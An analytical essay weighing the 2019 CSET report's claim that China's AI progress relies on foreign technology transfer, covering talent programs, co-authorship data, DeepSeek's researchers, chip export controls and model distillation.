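# The CSET argument that China's AI progress relies on foreign technology transfer

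## What did the 2019 report claim?

Technology transfer is the movement of technical knowledge, people or products from one country to another, whether through returning students, corporate purchases or espionage. In September 2019 two analysts at Georgetown University, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, published *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, a survey of how China acquires foreign knowledge of artificial intelligence. They argued that China supports its AI development with a large, decades-old acquisition system, and that its main methods are not illegal.

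A reader could take three claims from such a survey: that China uses foreign sources, that it gains from them because they make its AI better or cheaper, or that it depends on them, so that its progress would stop or slow greatly without them. Hannas and Chang document that China uses foreign sources and assert that it gains from them, but they do not show that it depends on them. Other people have believed that it does, and in 2025 the World Economic Forum published an article disputing the "prevailing narrative" that Chinese AI would falter without advanced chips, foreign capital or open research.

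### The authors and the system they describe

Hannas is a linguist who came to Georgetown from the CIA. In *Testimony before the House Committee on the Judiciary*, Hannas (2023) said he had managed the agency's work with openly available Chinese material on science and built a program to track China's transfers of American technology. Georgetown founded its Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Hannas calls the survey CSET's inaugural report.

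The report's framework predates CSET. In 2013 Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi published *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, which drew mainly on Chinese-language sources and said of China's acquisition system that "there is nothing like it in the world". Arturo Munoz reviewed the book favorably in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2015, but thought the title misleading because much of the book concerns open activity such as corporate research centers and study abroad. The 2019 survey applies the same emphasis on open activity to AI.

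Hannas dates the modern system from 1956, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a long-term science plan and the state began collecting foreign technical documents in bulk. China relied on the Soviet Union in those years. After 1978 it turned to joint research and overseas study, and from the late 1980s it cultivated associations of Chinese professionals abroad. Talent programs and returnee parks began in 1994. The programs pay scientists abroad to move to China, visit it or work for it part-time, and the parks are subsidized business parks for start-ups whose founders studied or worked abroad. National technology transfer centers followed in 2001, and company buyouts and start-up investments more recently. Hannas and Chang write that the main parts were in place by 2006 or 2007. Over the same decades, the targets shifted from components to the technology for making them, and then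 to basic science. The practice may be older than the modern system, as Hannas traces it to a nineteenth-century policy of keeping Chinese learning as the substance and borrowing Western learning for its applications.

### Legal, extralegal and illegal

Hannas and Chang sort the transfer routes by whether they are legal in the country the technology comes from. Legal transfers include direct purchases, company acquisitions and enrollment at American universities. Illegal ones include hacking, breach of contract and willful patent infringement. The third category is "extralegal" transfers, which pass through organizations that outsiders do not normally scrutinize, so nobody can know whether a given transaction broke the law. These organizations include technology transfer centers, recruiting websites and Sino-American professional associations.

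The "extralegal" category depends more on what observers know about a transfer than on what the participants do. It includes both a student alumni association and a front organization for a Chinese government office. It also complicates the report's best-known judgment, that the main practices behind AI transfers "are not illegal". The body of the report more carefully describes most routes as "not necessarily illegal" in themselves. Attending a conference is lawful, for example, but what someone takes away from it may not be, and often no one checks. The report's further claim that many transfers, "possibly most", are unmonitored and unknown outside China is therefore a guess, since by its own definition nobody can count them.

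Hannas and Chang write in an endnote that documented espionage cases in AI, "if they exist at all", are outside the scope of their study, which used only unclassified sources. They also set out to correct the belief that espionage is the main component of Chinese technology transfer. They can cite the 2013 book for technology in general, but they had no evidence of AI espionage to compare with the open routes, so their survey cannot rank the two for AI.

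### The argument, step by step

Stripped of its examples, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Chinese state plans call for foreign AI talent and know-how.
2. China already has well-established routes for acquiring foreign technology.
3. The same routes now carry AI.
4. The resulting mix of foreign and domestic work is effective, and China will therefore keep it.

In its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, China's State Council called for "speeding up the introduction of top AI talent and younger AI talent worldwide". It proposed "special channels and policies" for recruiting leading figures, encouraged Chinese firms to buy companies and open research centers abroad, and invited foreign AI companies to open research centers in China. Over the next nine months, the industry and education ministries issued plans with similar provisions. The State Council's plan is evidence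 only of intent, and it also included domestic measures, such as teaching AI in primary and secondary schools.

The existence of the older routes is about as well documented. Sources available for the 2019 report included American government reports and a 1991 manual in which two Chinese specialists explained how to collect foreign defense technology. Munoz notes that the manual's publisher sold it to the public.

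Hannas and Chang searched recent online postings to support the claim that these routes are now used to transfer AI, and found AI activity in sixteen kinds of venue. An association of Chinese scholars in McLean, Virginia, passed two AI-related projects to the city of Tangshan in 2010 and proposed eight in 2019. A Chinese exchange body listed about 6,570 instances of imported know-how, including AI-based work on human-computer interaction from Iowa State University. Hannas later told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that every venue from the earlier research, "without exception", was supporting AI.

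The list is good evidence that these transfer routes are used for AI, though some of it is weaker than the list's length implies. Many items are announcements, agendas and job notices, which show that a route is open to AI but not what was transferred through it. The report also interprets transfer broadly, counting a conference on AI in education that UNESCO held with the Chinese education ministry and an AI fair for secondary-school students.

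The claim that these programs are effective is a judgment. Hannas and Chang cite three things as "the best evidence" that China perceives a benefit: its use of the programs to reach parity in many disciplines, the growing number of programs, and their funding, which at times rivaled the budget for domestic research. (The spending figures cover 1997 to 2005, well before the current era of AI.) But the first assumes that the programs produced the parity, which is the point in dispute, and the other two measure only effort. Hannas and Chang also admit that they have no metric for who gains more from foreign laboratories in China or from Chinese state investment in American start-ups. Six years later, Hannas (2025) reasoned the same way in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Small Business & Entrepreneurship*, saying that the impact on American technology was "not quantifiable" but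 "obvious from the importance China attaches" to the enterprise.

China has pursued foreign technology transfer for more than sixty years, so the state presumably thinks it gets a return. But officials also have their own reasons to start programs, and the report describes ministries adding new incentive schemes to existing ones.

### Copying and creativity

Much of *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* reads like a warning about copying, but it also defends Chinese innovation. It calls China's reputation as a copycat "overstated" and says the country "can innovate on its own terms". It also describes the belief that liberal democracies have a creative advantage as "not well supported by evidence".

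The 2019 report concedes that China has historically shown less aptitude for breakthrough science than the West, and that cultural traditions are part of the reason. But it distinguishes between two kinds of creativity: rearranging the elements of a familiar problem, and noticing a likeness between two unrelated fields, which people associate with great breakthroughs. The report argues that China excels at rearrangement, and that rearrangement accounts for most of science. It adds that the scale of Chinese investment makes successes more likely, and that applying an idea may matter more than having it first.

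The report's last reason is that research has become so international, and the Chinese diaspora so much a part of it, that discussions of what "China" can and cannot do are "mostly meaningless". If so, it is also hard to measure how much China depends on foreigners, which is to a degree a problem for the report's own accounting.

A few sentences do suggest dependence. Hannas and Chang write that because AI algorithms are abstract, China's ability to tap new developments early "is critical to its success". They also describe China as having compensated for a "creativity problem" with other countries' ideas. But a claim of dependence would fit badly with the rest of the report. In their summary, foreign models "supplement indigenous research", and they never ask how fast Chinese AI would have progressed if the foreign routes had been closed.

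Their later statements are mostly consistent with this. In 2023 Hannas quoted a passage he had written with Chang, predicting that China's transfer practices "will not end when it achieves parity", which suggests that they did not see transfer as a crutch. In an interview with Kuo (2024) in *China's Bid to Lead the World in AI*, Chang called China's goal of AI leadership by 2030 "plausible, even probable". The exception is Hannas's Senate testimony, where he said that China's "reliance on foreign ideas has historical roots not easily overcome", though he acknowledged that its own accomplishments were growing.

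Later evidence supports the 2019 survey on this point. *Juggernaut or Embers of a Dying Fire* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes Western analysts who had expected political control to hurt China's ingenuity as "still searching for answers" after a year in which the Chinese company DeepSeek released AI models that rivaled Western ones.

### How coordinated is it?

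Hannas and Chang write in their conclusion that the Chinese state, Chinese organizations and the diaspora responded to the challenge of AI "with agility and in lockstep". Earlier, they describe much of the network as "disorganized and duplicative" and mostly the product of ad hoc initiatives. They say that how far anyone coordinates transfers across the routes "remains an open question".

Both descriptions have some support. The report can trace a theme from a State Council directive through ministry policies and recruitment calls to the posted minutes of associations abroad, which usually cite the original directive. It usually cannot trace the collection of a particular technology for a particular project back to an office that ordered it. Thousands of bodies reading the same published plan and competing for the same funds would leave much the same paper trail as bodies under a single command.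 "Lockstep" is therefore a fair description of the timing, but the evidence is too weak to apply it to control. Applying it that way is especially hard to justify for the diaspora, since the report itself states that professional associations vary in how closely they identify with China's interests.

Later statements weakened this qualification. *Untangling the Web* (Imbrie and Fedasiuk, 2020), another CSET paper, described "multiple, coordinated efforts" by the Chinese government. In 2025 Hannas told senators that the system had run "at the central government's direction since the 1950s" and that the idea of opportunistic individuals was "pure myth".

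### The cultural explanation

The 2019 report attributed technology transfer more to "a particular mindset" than to a system. It argued that borrowing other people's models carries less stigma in China than in the United States. The support for this is thin. The report mentioned Chinese articles on the need to "absorb" the world's ideas and quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee on start-ups that do not care where an idea came from. It also noted that American counterintelligence reports invariably rank China first among "informal" collectors of proprietary technology, but a ranking of how much countries collect does not explain why they do it.

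Hannas had made a bolder cultural argument in *The Writing on the Wall* (2003), where he blamed the writing systems of China, Japan and Korea for what he saw as a shortage of scientific breakthroughs. He reasoned that alphabets, unlike character-based scripts, train people in abstraction. Emily Eakin asked other scholars about this thesis for her *New York Times* article *Writing as a Block for Asians* (2003). The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that Hannas would have to study every culture with such a script before he could link script to creativity. J. Marshall Unger, a professor of Japanese, asked how anyone could know that writing was responsible and not some other feature of the culture. Hannas said that his claim concerned creativity in basic science and implied no lack of intellect. In a 2016 ChinaFile essay that does not mention Hannas, the historian Thomas Mullaney criticized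 the wider tradition of treating Chinese script as a handicap, pointing out that China had become an information-technology giant while keeping its characters.

The 2019 survey cites the 2003 book and keeps part of its premise, a Chinese preference for the concrete over the abstract, but drops the inference that China must therefore trail. In 2025 Hannas returned to the older theme, telling the Senate committee that a cultural leaning toward holistic thought "hinders progress in basic science".

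The main argument does not depend on any of this. Reading other people's results costs less than repeating their experiments, whatever script the reader uses, and Hannas and Chang say that China aims to reduce "the risk and cost of innovation".

### How much does copying bring?

A more serious challenge comes from a work that the 2019 report cites in support of the view it questions. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2018) disputed the common assumption that latecomers can close a military gap cheaply by borrowing from the leader. They argued that weapons have grown so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite the advantages of globalization and cyber espionage. Stolen blueprints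 do not supply the experience needed to build such aircraft. As Gilli and Gilli explained in *War on the Rocks*, a modern aircraft needs years of testing and refinement because extremely small imperfections can make the whole system fail or expose it to enemy countermeasures.

If this holds for AI, China could be acquiring a lot of foreign technology and gaining little from it, so its use of that technology would not show that it gains much or depends on foreigners. If it does gain little, whatever progress China has made must come mostly from its own work.

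But AI research can be easier to copy than a fighter jet. The Gillis themselves, in a paper for the NATO Defense College, say copying is hardest for naval and aerial platforms. AI researchers publish many of their methods, often with code, and anyone can download and run an exact copy of an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public. Hannas and Chang recognized part of this difference in 2019 when they wrote that AI transfers might be harder to observe because they require less physical access.

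The Gillis' argument probably holds up better for building a new leading model than for running someone else's. Manufacturing advanced chips leaves as little room for error as manufacturing any aircraft. Training a large model also takes practical judgment about which experiments to run and what to do when a run fails. Much of that judgment never appears in published papers and moves only with the people who have done the work.

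## How much does China's AI owe to people trained or recruited abroad?

If the judgment needed to train a leading model spreads mostly when people who have it move, China's reliance on foreign technology should be easiest to see in its workforce. Hannas and Chang looked at the workforce in 2019 and found a great deal of recruiting from abroad. Other researchers have since tracked individual scientists from job to job, which comes closer to showing how much China's AI depends on people trained or recruited abroad.

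### The talent programs

The Thousand Talents Plan, the best known of China's talent programs, began in 2008. It had recently stopped posting the names of the people it selected when Hannas and Chang did their research, so they searched online for the program's name together with the names of AI fields, and stopped at 100 examples. The people they found came overwhelmingly from the United States. Most were university professors, with specialties such as deep learning and robotics. Some held posts in both countries at once, and some had received support from both governments, including the US Department of Defense. A search on the education ministry's Changjiang Scholars program gave similar results.

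The sample size of 100 was chosen, so it doesn't estimate how many AI scientists the program recruited. The sample also came from a keyword search rather than a random draw, so the American majority may partly reflect who had a detailed résumé online.

Hannas told the House Judiciary Committee in 2023 that a 2020 search had found more than 100 participants in the Thousand Talents program, mostly from the United States and Europe, who were supporting Chinese AI programs. In 2021 his team extended the search to the other talent programs in a CSET database and found dozens to thousands of references to AI for each one. These references are strong evidence that the programs wanted AI specialists, but they don't show that the programs hired any, because advertisements alone would also have appeared in the search.

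A hundred recruits would be about half of one percent of the 18,232 AI specialists that Tsinghua University counted in China at the end of 2017, according to the South China Morning Post. That share probably understates their contribution. Tsinghua also found that China had only a fifth as many high-level AI researchers as the United States, and a few such people can make a large difference where they are scarce.

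Some returnees run large operations. Zhu Songchun heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which planned for a staff of 1,000. He was previously a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the US military agency DARPA had funded his research. In 2019 the head of machine intelligence at Alibaba's research academy had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon and had taught at Michigan State, and most of his team also had American backgrounds. These cases are better evidence than search results that China gains from foreign training, but they are weaker evidence that the talent programs brought scientists back, because scientists also return for jobs, money and family, and some would have returned without the programs.

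Research suggests the programs have been less successful than their reputation implies. Remco Zwetsloot, whom Hannas and Chang thank for contributing to their report, concluded in a 2020 Brookings Institution paper that China's talent plans had mixed results. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang examined the Young Thousand Talents program, the branch for early-career scientists. They found that its recruits were good researchers but, as a group, not top-tier before they moved. After moving, the recruits published more than comparable scientists who stayed overseas. Most of the gain came in papers that listed them as last author, the position usually held by the head of the laboratory. Shi, Liu and Wang attributed the gain to bigger budgets and larger teams.

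The *Science* study covers many fields, so its findings may not apply to AI. If they do, China gained from its recruits, but a good part of the gain came from what it spent on them after they arrived.

### Parks, associations and exchange bodies

For the returnee parks, Hannas and Chang read the official notices inviting applications from start-ups. Each notice lists up to ten fields that the state wants. AI first appeared on the list in 2017, in the notice for the 2018 cycle, where it ranked eighth. A year later it ranked second, behind advanced equipment manufacturing. They also searched the parks for companies working on AI, machine learning or intelligent manufacturing and found them in 22 places, from Shanghai to Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. They write that each of these companies had intellectual property that its founders created abroad or as a result of research abroad.

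The change in rank is good evidence that the parks responded quickly to the State Council's AI plan of July 2017. But it measures official demand, and the notices do not record how many companies applied or what happened to them. Applicants must typically show that they own the rights to their technology, though the authors say in an endnote that they do not know how strictly anyone enforces this.

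The other counts have similar gaps. The state exchange body's 6,570 items cover every field of technology, and Hannas and Chang do not say how many involve AI. The number could be a handful or several hundred. They name three: the Iowa State project, a wearable health monitor based on work at the Australian National University, and a camera from research at the University of Alabama.

The Virginia association's AI projects rose from two to eight, but it had transferred the two and only proposed the eight. Both numbers are also tiny for a group that claimed to have transferred some 1,440 projects to China by 2010. And "artificial intelligence" was a far more fashionable label in 2019 than in 2010, so some of the increase may reflect how projects were named. A slightly fuller example is an Atlanta federation of Chinese professionals. In 2017 ten of its members presented ten AI and robotics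 projects at a promotion meeting in Jiangsu province, though this doesn't show that any of them were transferred.

Judging how much these routes contributed to Chinese AI requires knowing what they transferred, whether it worked, and how soon China would have had it anyway. A founder who returns to China with a wearable health monitor has transferred technology. Whether that advanced Chinese AI depends on whether an engineer in Shenzhen could have built much the same thing that year, and none of the counts helps answer that.

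### Who writes the papers?

In their 2019 report, Hannas and Chang write that China has published more AI papers than any other country since 2006, but that "53% of these papers were co-authored by international collaborators". They use the second figure to qualify the first, which might suggest that the world learns more from China than China learns from the world. Their source is Tsinghua's *China AI Development Report* of 2018.

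Hannas and Chang's figure looks too high to describe all Chinese AI papers. In *Cross-border neural networks*, Laurenceson and Zhou (2019) used InCites, a database of peer-reviewed research, to calculate the share of AI publications with an author at a foreign institution. For China in 2018 it was 26.2 percent, half of what Hannas and Chang reported. The publisher Elsevier also found that Chinese AI researchers remained "relatively isolated", with little international cooperation and low mobility, partly because of the language barrier, according to Caixin Global (2019) in *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are ‘Isolated’*.

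The most likely explanation is that the 53 percent refers only to highly cited papers. China Banking News reported in *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding* that Tsinghua counted 369,588 Chinese AI papers between 1997 and 2017 but only 2,349 highly cited ones, fewer than one in a hundred. For Chinese science in general, Times Higher Education reported in *Majority of China's best natural science research spans borders* that papers with overseas co-authors made up more than half of the country's output in a selected group of high-quality journals, but less than a quarter of its papers overall. This evidence is circumstantial, and databases differ in what they count as AI. But if the explanation is right, Hannas and Chang applied a figure for highly cited papers to the whole field.

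The corrected version would still fit part of their argument, since China's most influential work would be its most international. But co-authorship is a poor guide to who depends on whom. A joint paper is evidence that two groups found each other useful, but it doesn't show which of them could have done the work alone. Laurenceson and Zhou found foreign co-authors on 41.5 percent of American AI publications and 65.8 percent of Australian ones, so by this measure China was the least reliant of the three. Researchers at Chinese institutions, not counting Hong Kong, appeared on just over half of the Australian papers among the world's most-cited one percent in 2017.

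### The researchers who stayed in America

Students are the largest route and the hardest for Hannas and Chang to measure. They found no credible number for Chinese nationals doing graduate or postdoctoral work on AI in the United States, and offered "very rough estimates" of 2,600 to 3,500. They called the long-term value of these students to the United States "a mixed bag", weighing security risks against the benefits of attracting talented people.

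How much China's AI owes to people trained abroad depends largely on how many of them return. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, examined this using a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, six were still in doctoral or postdoctoral posts, and the rest were split almost evenly between companies and professorships.

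Many Chinese AI researchers stayed in the United States despite years of political tension that many observers had expected to drive them out. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese students carry American AI back to China. If anything, the United States benefited more. Of the researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions, 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China.

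The sample leaves out anyone who had already returned to China by 2019, so the result measures one later flow, not the total number of returnees. A head count also treats all ten returnees alike, though some of them mattered a great deal. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, whose open-weight Kimi models many American start-ups now use.

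Sheehan and Zhuang were more worried about Chinese students who never come to the United States. Between NeurIPS 2019 and NeurIPS 2022, the share of top researchers working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent. The share with an undergraduate degree from China rose from 29 percent to nearly half. More of these graduates seemed to be staying in China for graduate school and work, although the 2022 data do not include an exact figure.

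Hannas and Chang's 2019 survey had already recorded one likely reason. It listed 43 Chinese universities with dedicated AI colleges or institutes, 28 of them founded in 2018. Those colleges were too new to explain the 2022 figures, but they show where the state was investing. China would have had less reason to build so many if it had expected to keep recruiting its experts from abroad.

### The people who built DeepSeek

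People on both sides of the argument now cite DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (April 2025) used OpenAlex, an open catalog of research that records the institutions authors list when they publish, to look up the 223 researchers credited on the company's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point. Most of the 49 had spent just one year in the United States.

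Johnston and Zegart updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, adding the papers on two newer models, V3.2 and V4. The number of authors grew to 356, 271 of whom had known affiliations.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
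| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

The 80 authors with American ties were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China.

News outlets have drawn opposite lessons from this work. In its coverage of the first study, The Washington Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek's sudden rise "came from homegrown researchers". The Decoder, a technology news site, highlighted the "reverse brain drain" that had given Chinese AI a boost. Zegart and Johnston make both points, which are compatible as descriptions. They conflict only when used to explain why DeepSeek succeeded, because each explanation requires an assumption about how the company would have done without its American-trained staff.

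DeepSeek is homegrown only if the majority of its authors, who have no recorded foreign experience, could have built much the same models alone. Their numbers are weak evidence for this. DeepSeek's author lists are generous, and of the 197 people on its V3 paper of December 2024, 30 worked on labeling data and 17 on business and compliance. The authors who mattered most may also have had more foreign experience than the rest. DeepSeek named the same four people as core contributors to both its 2024 coding model and R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, and OpenAlex lists a foreign affiliation for all four. Of the 31 people named on all seven papers, only ten have spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

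The opposite reading requires that the minority learned something in America that DeepSeek needed and could not have got elsewhere. Citations don't establish this, since they measure a researcher's standing, not their work at DeepSeek. Good students are also more likely to get a place abroad, and might have been just as good if they had stayed at home. Many in this minority spent only a year in the United States, and that year seems unlikely to account for much of what they did later.

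The 2025 study's data also contains errors. OpenAlex has probably merged some DeepSeek authors with other scientists of the same name. The American institutions in the study include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer center in Texas, which are unlikely places for people who build language models to have trained. The data also shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in China. Merging two people can add a foreign employer and a stranger's citations to the same profile, so it would inflate both the number of authors with American ties and their lead in citations. The data could also err in the other direction, because someone who took a degree abroad without publishing there would appear never to have left.

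But the more obvious errors make DeepSeek look more American than it was. Its staff are only one possible explanation of its success, along with the chips it could buy and anything it learned from the outputs of American models.

Career records also leave out where a researcher's teachers trained. A researcher who has never left China may have learned AI from a professor who studied abroad, and half of the returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample went on to teach at leading universities. "Homegrown" talent therefore depends more on foreign training than the DeepSeek figures suggest. But those professors are already in China and could keep training students even if no one else returned.

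## How much does it owe to foreign laboratories, investment, chips and models?

China can lose access to foreign companies and their products at short notice, but not the training of professors who have already returned. In November 2026 the US government moved to end some of that access. In 2019 Hannas and Chang described the companies in some detail but paid almost no attention to advanced chips and the outputs of American AI models, the two inputs that people now argue about most.

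### Laboratories and investors

By 2019 most of the big American companies in AI research had a presence in China. Microsoft had run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998 and announced a Shanghai branch in 2018. Google had an AI center in Beijing, Amazon had announced an AI research institute in Shanghai, and IBM had scientists in both cities. Hannas and Chang describe these laboratories as part of a bargain in which the companies get Chinese engineers and learn to adapt their products to Chinese tastes, and China expects them to share technology in return for access to its market.

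Chinese companies also opened laboratories and offices in the United States. The search company Baidu opened a deep learning institute in Sunnyvale, California, in 2013 and a second AI laboratory there in 2018. Tencent had an AI laboratory in Seattle, and Alibaba had offices in Sunnyvale and near Seattle. Hundreds of smaller AI companies with Chinese owners or investors had an American presence.

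Hannas and Chang had "no metric" for who gained more from the American laboratories in China, and it's hard to imagine a good one. In 2015, for example, four researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory published ResNet, a design for very deep neural networks that developers around the world adopted. Microsoft paid for the work, China had four researchers with more experience, and developers elsewhere could use the design for free.

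Hannas and Chang thought that investors mattered more than laboratories. ZhenFund, a Beijing fund for early-stage companies, had about 33 AI companies in its portfolio, many of them with offices in the United States. Hannas and Chang also cited the market analysts CB Insights, who counted 641 Chinese investments in American AI technology, worth $19 billion in total, between 2012 and mid-2017.

That total probably overstates investment in AI. Hannas and Chang say it also includes robotics and augmented and virtual reality, and the title of the CB Insights article calls these and AI "hot areas" for Chinese investment, which suggests that the count may cover technology companies in general. The total also measures money going into American companies, which is a poor guide to the knowledge coming out, because some investors get a board seat and see everything while others see only the accounts.

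A takeover would transfer more, because the buyer gets the patents and usually the staff. The State Council's 2017 AI plan encouraged such purchases, but Hannas and Chang don't name any foreign AI company that a Chinese buyer took over.

### Chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips working together, and the best ones come from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced chips out of China. In *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described how Chinese companies still obtain computing power through purchase, smuggling and rental.

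Some chip purchases are legal. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing license applications for Nvidia's previous-generation H200 chip case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Beijing then approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and press reports suggested that more than 400,000 of the chips could reach China's leading AI companies.

Smuggling cases have become very large. In March 2026 American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates, alleging that they diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China and used dummy servers to deceive auditors. In another case, warehouse workers relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and declared them as "adapters". Nobody knows the total amount of smuggling, because prosecutions cover only what investigators find.

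Chinese companies can also use foreign chips without importing them, by renting chips in data centers abroad and using them over the internet. ByteDance, which created TikTok, was reportedly using about 36,000 of Nvidia's advanced B200 chips in Malaysia this way. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in the development of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model. In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with banned Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

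On November 19, 2026, a US rule meant to stop such rentals took effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), says the rule is intended to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 330 B200 chips, and ByteDance's reported Malaysian supply is more than a hundred times as large. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

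The rule also shows that Hannas and Chang's legal categories can be unstable. In April the Select Committee complained that American restrictions on renting chips were "non-existent", which would make renting a legal transfer. By November, according to Morrison Foerster, the government was making "contestable assertions" about the legality of some earlier arrangements.

Moonshot's own expectations are the closest available evidence to a direct test of dependence. If the company lost overseas computing entirely, the time between its major releases could double from six months to a year or longer, people familiar with it said, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would be a severe slowdown, though Moonshot would still be releasing models. The forecast is anonymous and describes the worst case for one start-up.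 Larger companies with licensed H200s in China might lose less.

Developers can make up some of the loss with better design. Z.AI, another Chinese start-up, has fallen behind schedule on a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. In the meantime it released a model with 750 billion, and says a new design lets that model match others about three or four times as large.

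*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, estimates how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. The looser policy would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The tighter one would end H200 licenses and strictly limit rentals and smuggling.

| US computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
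|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tighter controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

By these estimates, tighter controls would greatly reduce China's computing power in the short run. By 2030 their effect would depend mostly on how many chips China's own factories could make, and if production grew quickly, the two policies would leave China with fairly similar amounts of computing power. However, a country with a fifth of the chips doesn't necessarily have models a fifth as good.

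### Distillation

American models can also supply training data. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help build 10,750 training examples, then trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

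The dispute is mainly about distillation without permission. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running "industrial-scale campaigns" against its models. According to the Select Committee, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The number of exchanges is roughly 1,500 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project, but it doesn't show how much the three companies' models improved.

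US officials have since made the accusation themselves. In July Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

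Chinese officials responded to similar complaints at a meeting in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official familiar with the exchange. Distillation is indeed standard among developers around the world, and Kratsios himself called legitimate distillation fair.

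But that reply doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Hannas and Chang did not discuss distillation, but they classed breach of contract as an illegal transfer, so distillation that violates those terms would belong in that category. Despite the title of its report, the Select Committee says that it uses "steal" in a broad sense and that existing law does not clearly cover some of the conduct it describes.

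Sources disagree about how much Chinese companies gain from distillation. The US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them gave figures, and each account is roughly what one would expect from that side.

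Z.AI's late model is more useful evidence because it shows what happened when distilling American models became harder. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If so, Z.AI had been counting on the outputs of American models to finish on time. However, the source is anonymous, and the safeguards explain only part of the delay.

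Distillation can pass on selected skills, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the developer still needs plenty of computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation therefore better explains how a country stays a few months behind the leader than how it could move ahead.

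### Could China do without them?

The Select Committee makes the strongest claim of dependence. It concluded that "China could not field a competitive AI industry" without imported chipmaking equipment, restricted American chips rented through other countries, imported high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor), and capabilities stolen from American models.

The committee's case is strongest on hardware. China spent $38 billion on products and services from foreign chipmaking-equipment companies in 2024. Its chipmakers can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest features on a chip, so they make advanced chips by slower methods that produce more defective chips. The committee cites an estimate that 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's Ascend AI chips come out usable, compared with 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

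Another estimate in the same report gives less support to the idea that China's dependence will last. The United States and its partners made about 3,090 times as much high-bandwidth memory as China in 2025, but are projected to make 70 times as much in 2026. That gap would still be enormous, but the change is what one would expect of a Chinese industry that has just started and is growing fast.

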